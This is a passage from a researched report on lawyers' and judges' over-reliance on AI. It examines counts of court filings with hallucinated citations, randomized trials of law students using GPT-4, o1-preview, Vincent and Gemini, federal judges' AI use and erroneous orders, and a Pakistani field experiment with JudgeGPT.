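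Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these figures don't establish which group makes more errors. Judges may also read some filings more sceptically than others. Lee quotes one judge who urged "extreme caution" with authorities cited by litigants in person (people without lawyers).

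The 114 cases Pfefferkorn studied involved 129 firms and public offices. Half were solo practices and another 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers, so about 90% were solo or small. Lawyers for plaintiffs were responsible in 56% of the cases and lawyers for defendants in 31%.

The 90% figure doesn't establish that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would supply most of the cases even if every lawyer were equally likely to make this mistake. Nobody has measured what share of AI-assisted court filings small firms produce, which we would need to know to tell whether 90% is high. Large firms may also have more people who can catch an error before it reaches a judge, so their lawyers could trust AI just as much and still appear in fewer cases.

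The figures on tools have a similar weakness. Only 34 of the 114 cases named one. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five and LexisNexis's tools in three, with some cases naming more than one. ChatGPT may appear most often because it is worse for legal research or because more lawyers use it. The Westlaw and LexisNexis cases do show that paying for a specialist product doesn't prevent errors if nobody checks its output.

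### What lawyers tell judges

Schwartz said he did not know ChatGPT could invent a case, which was plausible in early 2023. Pfefferkorn found that many lawyers in her sample had not understood that AI tools can be inaccurate, even though her cases run to October 2025. Bloomberg Government reports that judges have become less patient as awareness has spread. Ignorance can't explain some cases. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. After he was told that he had cited an invented precedent, he promised not to do it again, then cited non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence.

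Delegation is easier to confirm, because a court can establish who drafted a document and who signed it. Vaquill AI's summaries of the orders include several examples. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, an immigration case, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments and the firm's attorneys did not vet their citations. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer drafted two briefs with an AI research tool and relied on "staff" to supervise the output. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm produced an outline with several AI tools, and lawyers at a second firm built it into a brief without checking it. The person who signs a document may not know that it contains AI output to check.

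Lawyers often cite time pressure too. Pfefferkorn, drawing on a 404 Media report about lawyers' explanations, describes heavy caseloads, health problems and caring responsibilities, which weigh most on lawyers who practise alone. These pressures are real, but many overworked lawyers check their citations and never have to explain themselves to a judge. Without comparing them with the lawyers who didn't check, nobody can say how much the pressure matters. Time pressure doesn't explain *Mata* very well, since the court had given Schwartz an extra month.

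In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, another lawyer "enhanced" his drafts with ChatGPT and then ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors. He may have thought of this as checking, and it was more independent than asking ChatGPT about its own output, but 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were still fabricated. He admitted that he had not read the enhanced versions before filing them.

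All of these explanations come from people trying to avoid punishment. Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 cases in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* and reports that, according to many of the judges, admitting AI use was the simplest way to reduce a sanction. A lawyer who knowingly took the risk therefore has good reason to admit using AI but claim not to have known about its faults. Judges have caught some false accounts. One Colorado lawyer blamed an intern, then admitted six days later that he had used ChatGPT himself. The explanations help identify what can go wrong, but counting them would not show how often each problem occurs.

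### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of recorded cases is the product of four quantities:

recorded cases = filings × share written with AI × share of those that reach the court with a hallucination × share of those that a judge writes about and a researcher finds

The third quantity comes closest to measuring over-reliance, but court records alone can't isolate it. The count could double because people became more careless, or because more people used AI with the same care as before.

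*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, another legal software company, compares about 955 documented US cases of such errors with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. But most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI. If AI had helped write something in one case in 20, an assumed figure, the rate among those cases would be about one in 2,100.

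Even that is tiny compared with the error rates in the previous section. At GPT-5.1's rate of false citations, about three in four documents with 20 unchecked citations would contain at least one false one. The gap may exist because most people check, because most AI-assisted filings cite few cases, or because most false citations go unnoticed. All three explanations are probably true to some extent, but they imply very different levels of over-reliance on AI.

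The chance of being caught has also changed. Opposing lawyers find many of the false citations, and they now have a financial reason to look. Bloomberg Government reports that they have learned to ask for the cost of exposing false citations, and that a court in Illinois ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that found theirs. Three years of publicity have also given judges reason to be suspicious. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person with the skill or database access to check.

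### Growing use, and a falling count

The best evidence on how fast AI use has grown comes from complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, randomly sampled 200 federal civil complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. The table shows the shares for the last three years beside Vaquill AI's count of US decisions in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer.

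| Year | Complaints flagged as containing AI text | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.5% | 14 |
| 2025 | 10.5% | 207 |
| 2026 | 18.0% (early 2026) | 361 (to October 10) |

The number of decisions grew about fifteenfold in 2025, but it would only have tripled if nothing had changed except the share of filings written with AI. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of filings flagged as written with AI grew 1.7 times, and decisions are on course to grow about 2.2 times at their current pace. Growing use can therefore account for a good part of the recent rise, but only a small part of the jump in 2025. Better detection and a more thorough search for decisions probably explain some of the rest, and greater carelessness may too.

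These comparisons are rough. The flagged shares rest on seven complaints for 2024 and 21 for 2025. Complaints mainly set out facts, and lawyers cite most of their cases in later briefs, where AI use may have grown at a different rate. Some filers may also have checked their AI-written complaints line by line.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind the detector did not include legal text, and that such tools disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which answers much of this objection because those were legal documents too. That result doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses, especially after someone has edited it. The response also says the sample consists of self-represented litigants' filings, but the sample includes lawyers' complaints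 and under-represents people without lawyers. The missed AI text and this under-representation both suggest that 18% is more likely to be too low than too high.

The number of self-represented litigants has also grown. Shah and Levy found that their share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Household debt and weaker federal enforcement may explain part of this, as Georgetown Law says, but more litigants without lawyers would mean more unchecked citations whatever the cause of the increase. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that, in two categories of federal case, self-represented plaintiffs' complaints that looked AI-written contained more citations than those that did not.

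The quarterly count has started to fall in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If AI use is still rising, a real decline would mean that fewer AI-assisted filings contain hallucinations or that courts catch fewer of them.

But the decline may not be real, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The four quarterly figures account for 1,390 of his 2,334 cases, and the other 944 date from before 2026. In late December 2025 the database held about 712, so he has since added some 230 older decisions, an increase of about a third. If decisions found later raised the third-quarter figure by 23%, it would match the first quarter's.

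The errors may also be getting harder to see. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) cites a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. The briefs in *Farris* contained three invented quotations and misstated what two courts had decided. But every case they cited was real, so checking whether the cases existed, which exposed the *Mata* brief, would not have revealed the errors.

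## Do lawyers and law students catch AI errors when tested?

Court records can't show how often lawyers catch AI errors, because an error that a lawyer catches never reaches a judge. An experiment could, if the researchers knew which errors the AI output contained and counted how many the participants missed. Four randomized trials have tested AI help with legal work, on about 490 law students in all, but they focused mainly on speed, quality and learning, and none planted errors for the students to find. One trial came closest to measuring over-reliance by counting the hallucinations left in the students' finished work.

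### Faster work with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first trial, which ran in the summer of 2023. Fifty-nine University of Minnesota law students completed four assignments that a junior lawyer might get: a complaint, a contract between a homeowner and a house painter, an employee handbook page on breaks for pumping breast milk, and a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergen warning. One group used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook page and the memo. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

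| Task | Average grade without GPT-4 (out of 4.0) | With GPT-4 | Average minutes without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 |
| Handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 |

Only the contract grades improved by a statistically significant amount, about two-thirds of the step from a B to a B+. Time savings were significant for all four tasks, from 12% for the memo to 32% for the contract. Where GPT-4 improved quality, it helped the weaker students most.

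These grades are weak evidence about errors. The memo grades barely changed, which could mean that GPT-4 made few mistakes, that the students corrected them, or that uncorrected mistakes offset improvements elsewhere. Most of the tasks were also unlikely to lead GPT-4 to invent law. The researchers gave students the legal elements of each claim for the complaint and the four cases they needed for the memo, so only the handbook required students to find the law themselves.

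The time savings are just as hard to interpret. Daniel Schwarcz, a Minnesota law professor who co-wrote three of the four trials, says in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026) that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly. Students who finished in a third less time may have had little to correct or may not have corrected it. They had watched about two hours of training videos, which told them to think through an assignment before asking GPT-4. But their instructions also described a client who wanted to keep the bill down, and told them to stop once they would feel comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. They recorded only their total time on each task, so it is unknown how much of it they spent checking.

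### Hallucinations left in the finished work

The second trial took place in October 2024, after AI tools had improved. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and Vincent AI, a retrieval-augmented research tool from the legal publisher vLex. Both companies provided free access but did not fund the study.

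The 127 students, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, each completed six tasks: two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, the tasks included a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement and a persuasive letter. Graders did not know which tool a student had used. Each tool raised the overall quality of work on four of the six tasks, and Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six.

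Neither tool consistently improved accuracy, and students who used Vincent were less accurate on one task than students who worked without AI. Graders liked the Vincent work in large part for its clarity, organisation and professionalism. In a separate reading that was not blind, the researchers also noticed that AI-assisted work was more polished and largely free of typos. A supervisor who treats sloppy writing as a sign of hurried research would get less warning from documents like these.

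The researchers then counted the remaining hallucinations, including made-up facts and sources. The counts below come from the March 2025 draft, which vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes. The last column assumes that all 127 students finished two assignments in each condition, for a total of 254 per row.

| Condition | Hallucinations left in | Per 100 assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 3 | 1.2 |
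| No AI | 4 | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 11 | 4.3 |

vLex advertised the result as proof that its tool hallucinates less than people do, but the difference is a single hallucination across some 500 assignments. The gap between o1-preview and no AI is more substantial and still uncertain. If hallucinations were independent of each other and equally likely in both conditions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12% of the time.

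Each of the 11 is an error that a trained student, who knew that somebody would grade the work, failed to catch. To turn that into a catch rate, we would also need to know how many hallucinations o1-preview produced in the first place:

hallucinations left = hallucinations produced × (1 − catch rate)

The count covers only finished work, so it doesn't show what share of the model's errors the students caught. The 11 errors that remained could mean the students caught one of 12 (8%) or 99 of 110 (90%). Vincent's low count is also ambiguous, because the tool may have invented very little or the students may have used its sources to remove what it invented.

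The students also misjudged how much each tool had helped them. They considered o1-preview better for speed and Vincent better for quality, although o1-preview had improved quality more. GIPA's *The research synthesis* (2026), a survey of about fifty works on AI and education, reports that participants rated AI about equally helpful on all six tasks, even though it did not improve the quality of the non-disclosure agreement. Students in the earlier GPT-4 trial had done better. Before they saw any grades, they correctly guessed which tasks GPT-4 had helped with. In Lee and See's terms, the later group's trust had poor resolution.

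In *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers, especially junior ones, often struggle to understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them. If they are right, the lawyers who most need AI's help are also the least able to check its answers.

### Using AI at the start of a task

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz ran the most informative of the four trials in the autumn of 2025 and published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. They expected that students who used AI to digest the law would understand it less well and would struggle when they later had to work without AI. They gave about 100 second- and third-year Minnesota students four tasks in one sitting of about three hours. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

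| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short memo stating a legal rule, from five supplied sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

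According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, all four tasks concerned servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind whoever later owns an object. The subject was deliberately obscure, so few students would have known the answer already.

In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the students in the AI group had instructions to upload the sources and ask Gemini for the rule, then read the sources themselves, check the answer against them and ask follow-up questions. The trial therefore tested AI use by students who had been told to verify the answers, and it can't show how many would have checked without being told to.

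GIPA gives the most detailed results. The AI group's first memos scored 60% higher than the control group's, which put the average AI user at the 71st percentile of quality and the average student without AI at the 25th. The groups did almost equally well on the closed-book questions, with 3.88 and 3.86 correct answers out of six. Nobody could use AI to write the second memo, but the students who had used it earlier scored 24% higher.

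The advantage of students who had used Gemini disappeared on the second memo once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first. Schwarcz concludes that AI gave students a better understanding of the rule, which they carried into the next task.

But if the students had understood it better, they might also have scored higher on the closed-book questions, and they didn't. A simpler explanation is that they had better notes. They could consult their first memo while writing the second, and GIPA attributes the gain to this. The notes explain both results without any difference in understanding, though Schwarcz may still be partly right, because six multiple-choice questions measure understanding only roughly.

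Over-reliance is a risk here because notes help only if they are correct. If Gemini had misstated the rule and a student had missed the error, it would have carried over into the second memo, when the student no longer had AI to consult. Such errors seem to have been rare in the trial. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas writes in an article on the study that the AI hallucinated no more than the humans did. Checking was also unusually easy because all the law the students needed was in a 12-page packet of fewer than 5,000 words. A lawyer researching an open question has no such packet, so omissions are much harder to catch.

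A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for the control group to absorb the sources and write a memo. Schwarcz replied that he and his colleagues had tested the limit beforehand, that students had a financial incentive to do well, and that the control group used 69 minutes on average, against about 61 for the AI group. He took this as a sign that the control group had enough time. But an average so close to the limit could just as well mean that many students ran out of time, and he acknowledged that nobody knows how they divided it between reading and writing. The AI group may therefore have done better partly because Gemini left them less rushed. That would benefit lawyers, who often work to deadlines, but it isn't evidence that AI teaches people law.

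### Using AI to revise

For the trial's final task, Bednar and his co-authors gave everyone Gemini to polish their second memo. They expected this to improve everyone's work, and the weakest memos most. Students who had scored below average did improve, but those who had scored above average got worse. The student with the highest score lost 8.08 points, while the one with the lowest gained 1.91.

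Some of this decline might have happened without AI. The best-scoring memos in any batch probably had some luck in the grading and would tend to score a little lower if graded again, an effect called regression to the mean. A third group that revised without Gemini would have shown how much of the decline that effect explains, but everyone had Gemini for this task.

Schwarcz thinks students deferred to the AI, though he calls this speculation. They had been working for nearly three hours and had 20 minutes left. In his experience, AI makes small wording changes that make the meaning vaguer, and writers miss them because they already know what they meant. He believes the strongest students were too tired and rushed to notice that the edits they accepted made their memos less precise and more repetitive.

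If so, this is over-reliance that no citation check would reveal, because every case in the memo could be real and accurately described. It would also count as over-reliance under Schemmer and colleagues' stricter method, since a student who replaces a precise sentence with a vaguer one at the AI's suggestion has gone from right to wrong.

Schwarcz suspects that the revision task and its short time limit were to blame, rather than a weak model. In his earlier research, GPT-4 helped weaker students and hurt stronger ones, but when he and his colleagues tested o1-preview and Vincent, the strongest students gained too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was newer than both. Models have improved again since then, and nobody has repeated the revision task with one from late 2026. A better model would presumably make fewer bad edits, but students would still need to spot any that remained.

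The University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Nicholas Bednar ’16, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen, and Daniel Schwarcz Co-Author* (2026) quotes the four professors' advice that lawyers not rely on AI when they are under severe time pressure or mentally tired. Lawyers who have filed documents containing AI hallucinations often blame those conditions, which are also when a tool that saves a third of the time is most attractive.

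### Highlights and summaries

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) studied a much more limited kind of help. They asked 206 students from a range of American law schools to read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. They randomly assigned students to receive a one-sentence summary of each complaint, highlighting of the words that had most influenced the summary, both, or neither. A commercial Thomson Reuters tool produced the summaries and highlighting.

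Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30%, with no measurable loss of quality. The summaries had no effect, and students with both features were faster than those with no help but slower than those with highlighting alone. Possibly, students couldn't answer detailed questions from a single sentence such as "Defendant wrongfully attempted to collect a debt", so they had to read the complaint anyway, and highlighting helped them find the right passage. A related study with the same participants found that highlighting did not change the share of time they spent on each part of the document. This is some reassurance against errors of omission, since students evidently did not skip the sections the tool left unhighlighted.

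Nielsen and colleagues removed the bad summaries before the study, so the students had none to catch. Two lawyers rated the tool's summaries of 100 complaints, and the researchers used only complaints from the 58 whose summaries both lawyers considered ready to publish. Nine of the other summaries had neither lawyer's approval and would have made a good test of whether students notice when a summary is wrong.

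An earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, which Nielsen and colleagues describe, came closer to testing how professionals check AI work. Two legally trained employees reviewed the tool's summaries for correctness and style. Highlighting cut their average time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83, and they said it increased their trust in the summaries. Although they could submit only work of acceptable quality, the researchers did not score it, so it is unknown whether the faster reviews missed more mistakes, and two reviewers would have been too few to tell.

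### Would practising lawyers do better?

All four trials used students, and three recruited some or all of them from the same law school. Experienced lawyers may well catch more errors. They know more law, so a wrong answer is more likely to surprise them, and they have spent years finding faults in junior colleagues' work. Schwarcz predicts that senior lawyers will get more out of AI for this reason, but he has not tested this. He estimates that a test would need at least 100 senior lawyers for three hours each, and he has not found the funding.

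Experience gives only limited protection against AI errors in other professions, as Dratsch's mammogram study showed with radiologists. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment in which management consultants who did worse with AI than without it had tended to adopt its output blindly.

The largest study of people already working in law is a field study of legal aid, the free legal help that charities and public bodies give people on low incomes. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 legal aid professionals paid AI tools for up to two months. The tools included ChatGPT with GPT-4, Claude 3 and the legal assistant CoCounsel, according to Law360's *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants*. 90% of participants said they had become more productive, and 75% intended to keep using AI. A randomly chosen subset also received office hours, examples from colleagues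 and other assistance, and did significantly better on a range of measures.

Chien and Kim did not test whether participants caught errors, and the productivity figure is the participants' own estimate. Participants did limit the damage an error could do by using AI mostly to summarise documents, translate, write first drafts, and do preliminary research or confirm what they already thought. For these tasks, a lawyer either has the source at hand or will do more work before anyone relies on the result. This selective trust is sensible, but it protects clients only if lawyers actually do the later work.

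In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, said that misleading summaries and misread cases were harder to detect than obviously false citations. One defender had found that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis wrote plausible text but often cited cases that did not support it. For example, if asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, such a tool might describe a split among the courts and cite a decision that mentions no split.

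That lawyer caught the problem by reading the case. But interviews can't measure how many errors lawyers miss, because lawyers can describe only the ones they noticed. Surveys of checking habits, such as the one John and colleagues gave to 380 Indian law students, have a similar limit, because someone who reports checking every citation may still check badly.

None of these studies measures how often practising lawyers catch errors that researchers have planted, but researchers in other fields have run tests of this kind. In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, second-year economics and management students assessed the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Only 20% of them identified the hallucinations, even though evaluating the answers was the whole task and counted towards their grade. Academically stronger students did better. A lawyer with a deadline has other things to do besides look for errors,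 which should make detection harder, but also knows far more about law than most second-year students know about their subject.

Medical researchers have used a design that would suit law well. EndoAI (2026) reports that Da Teng and colleagues gave 111 medical students 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A third of the students received correct AI explanations, a third misleading ones of similar length and format, and a third none. The unaided group lets researchers separate the harm done by bad advice from the difficulty of the questions, which the mammogram study could not do. A legal version could give lawyers some research memos with no errors and others with a known number of invented cases, misstated holdings and missing authorities. It would measure how often lawyers catch each kind of error and how often they reject correct work.

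## How do judges use AI, and what errors have passed them?

If a lawyer cites an invented case and the judge doesn't catch it, the case may end up in a court order that decides somebody's rights. Judges and their staff also use AI for their own research, so some errors begin in the judge's office.

### A survey of federal judges

The best figures on how US judges use AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers emailed a short survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in four kinds of federal court, and 112 (22.3%) answered. Of those who answered, more than 60% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft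 documents filed in cases, and the same number said they used it to make decisions.

With 112 answers, the 60% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points if the judges who replied were typical, but they may not be. About a third of the bankruptcy judges in the sample replied, but only six of the 51 appeals judges did. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, or judges who use it may have been reluctant to say so. A random sample is a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges, as Linna argues in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), but 390 of the 502 judges in this sample did not reply.

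The answers were also inconsistent. About half the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", but 15 of them had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. These 15 may not think of the AI features in a legal database as AI. Judges also reported that other people used AI for legal research in 39.8% of chambers (judges' offices), but several said they did not know whether or how their staff used it.

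More judges had used Westlaw's AI research tools (38.4%) than ChatGPT (28.6%). One judge wanted access to the AI features of the two main legal databases, trusting them to find genuine cases. It is reasonable to trust them for that, but Magesh and colleagues' tests of earlier versions show that such tools can also misstate real cases. Other judges were warier. One said that citing a hallucinated case was a firing offence in their chambers. Another said that a law clerk, after finishing a memo, had asked an AI tool out of curiosity to write one on the same question, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

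A third of the judges permitted AI use in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it and 24.1% had no official policy. The survey's questions about use didn't cover how often anyone checked the output, so the survey can't show whether these judges over-rely on AI.

### Three false orders in 2025

A Georgia trial court relied on two non-existent cases when it refused to reopen a divorce, though the judge may never have used an AI tool. The husband had notified his wife of the divorce only by publication, and she argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her. According to Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing and appears to have prepared the court's order. Courts often ask one side to draft an order for the judge to sign.

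On appeal, the wife pointed out that the order cited invented cases. The husband's lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. In June 2025 the Court of Appeals cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed. The court could only speculate that AI had written the brief, and it made no finding on who or what had put the invented cases into the order.

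Georgia judges have signed other orders like this. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports a June 2026 appeals decision about an order that the plaintiffs' lawyers had drafted. The order cited at least one hallucinated case, misquoted others and ignored binding Georgia precedent, and the trial court noticed none of these errors. A month earlier, the state's Supreme Court had sanctioned a lawyer who prepared an order with hallucinated cases. One trial judge in Fulton County has since issued a *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Emadi, 2026) that covers citations in both proposed orders and briefs.

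In two federal cases, the errors came from the judge's own staff. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey declined to dismiss investors' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion quoted passages that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). Three weeks later, CorMedix's lawyer wrote to the court about the errors without mentioning AI, and Neals withdrew the opinion. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that his corrected opinion reached the same result in August.

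The other order was a temporary restraining order that Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued on July 20 in a civil rights case. It referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case. The defendants asked him to correct it, and he replaced it three days later. In an August order he called the mistakes "clerical". A letter from Senator Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, cites a news report from that month that Wingate would not explain them.

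Both judges explained what had happened in October, after Grassley wrote to them. Neals said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, without telling anyone and against chambers policy. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order, and that an early draft had gone out without the usual review. He explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

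FedScoop reports that Neals had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but only verbally. He then put the ban in writing and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, added several levels of review. The review is probably the more useful change, since the intern had broken the earlier ban and nobody had noticed. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printed copy of each cited case. Printing the cases will expose any that don't exist, but it would not have revealed the parties and allegations in the Mississippi order that had no connection to the case. A reviewer could find those only by comparing the draft with the case file.

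The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal judges and their staff on July 31, eleven days after Wingate's order. The guidance recommends that they independently verify everything AI produces and cautions them against delegating decisions to AI.

In all three cases, the losing side found the errors. The winning side has little reason to look for mistakes in an order that favours it, and a losing party without a lawyer may not know how to find them. The two federal judges said nothing publicly about AI until a senator asked. Other orders with such errors have probably gone unnoticed, but nobody knows how many.

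### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it retrieves ten passages from about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and statutes, then writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the source.

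The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. Every judge took a course of six lectures, but only the targeted course taught judges how to use JudgeGPT in their work and guard against its errors. The last two columns show use per judge after 40 weeks.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Logins | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | nearly 60 | over 200 |
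| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | about 20 | under 50 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | none | none |

Mehmood and colleagues describe this as a fourfold increase in use from targeted training. With statistical controls, they estimate a larger gap in prompts, roughly eight to one. But in a survey about three months after the course, 55% of the control group said they used some generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The experiment therefore compares judges who had this tool with judges who often used others.

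### From open questions to editing

The targeted course warned judges about open questions, which are general questions about the law not tied to a particular statute or precedent. JudgeGPT was more likely to hallucinate on these, and the answers were harder to check. The course recommended editing and summarising as safer uses. A judge can check an edited paragraph against the original and a summary against the full document, but has to research the law to check the answer to an open question.

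Judges appear to have followed this advice, based on the chat logs. Those with targeted training used JudgeGPT more than the generic group did for improving text and summarising, and less for open questions. They also seemed more likely to reach a decision themselves and then ask the tool to put it into words.

These results describe the mix of tasks, but the trained judges also sent far more prompts, so training can make the average prompt safer and still increase the number of risky ones. Suppose open questions fell from 40% of prompts to 20%. An untrained judge who sent 50 prompts would have asked 20 open questions, while a trained judge who sent 200 would have asked 40.

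Many prompts were still risky. Nearly 60% asked JudgeGPT to explain law, procedure or legal concepts. About a fifth asked it to do a judge's central tasks, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little input. Editing with AI has risks too. In the Minnesota trial, the strongest law students' memos got worse after they revised them with AI. The course told judges to verify answers against the sources, but the platform's records of logins and chats don't show how often they did.

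### More cases resolved

Pakistan's court statistics cover districts, not individual judges. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared 118 districts according to the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in the first round, in March 2024. They estimated that, in 2024,

additional cases resolved = 9,239 × share of judges trained.

In the median district, this share was about 20%, which gives 1,848 additional cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201 cases a year.

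The same formula implies that each trained judge resolved about 32% more cases (9,239 ÷ 29,201), unless the training also made their colleagues faster. This is a surprisingly large effect for a tool that judges opened once or twice a week. Judges volunteered for the study, so a district's share depended partly on how many signed up. Districts with keen judges may have been improving for other reasons. Mehmood and colleagues found little sign of this in the figures before 2024, but they have only one year of data after the rollout. The generic and control groups did not start their courses until 2025, so the case figures also can't separate the tool's effect from that of the training.

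### Can appeals or text scores reveal over-reliance?

Losing parties did not appeal more often when the share of trained judges rose, as they might have if judges had resolved cases faster by accepting bad AI answers. The average was 19.4 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of trained judges lowered this rate by less than 1%. The fall is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, and it is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes at once.

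An error affects the appeal rate only if the losing party notices it and has the money and motivation to appeal. Suppose AI added a serious legal error to 2% of trained judges' decisions, and one in 50 of the affected losing parties appealed because of it. In a district where 20% of judges had training, every 1,000 cases would include four additional errors but lead to only 0.08 additional appeals. The estimate's margin of error is about 0.19, so the study would probably have missed that increase. If one in five had appealed, the increase would have been 0.8, which the study would almost certainly have detected. The result is therefore good evidence against a large increase in errors that losing parties could see, but weak evidence about subtler errors.

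Well-written decisions might also discourage appeals whether or not they are correct. The figures cover only appeals to other judges within the trial courts, because it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse these decisions.

Mehmood and colleagues also compared opinions that 259 judges wrote before and after the course. An AI model, GPT-5-mini, rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group, although the estimate of this difference is imprecise. Two Pakistani lawyers who read a sample agreed with the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, so the score is a fair measure of how good an opinion looks to an experienced reader.

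The model scored opinions on clarity, presentation of facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. A reader can judge all of these without opening the cited cases, so an opinion could score well and still cite false law. Another measure counted references to statutes and precedents as legal arguments, so an invented precedent would have raised the count. The judges also chose which opinions to submit for their coursework. Researchers could test for false citations directly by looking up every citation in the roughly 4,000 opinions collected and comparing any false ones with what JudgeGPT had told the judge.

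### Judges often override risk scores

Judges had experience with algorithms long before chatbots. Many American courts use risk scores, which draw on a few facts, such as age and criminal history, to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these scores in bail, sentencing and parole. It concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and finds no sign that judges relied on them too much.

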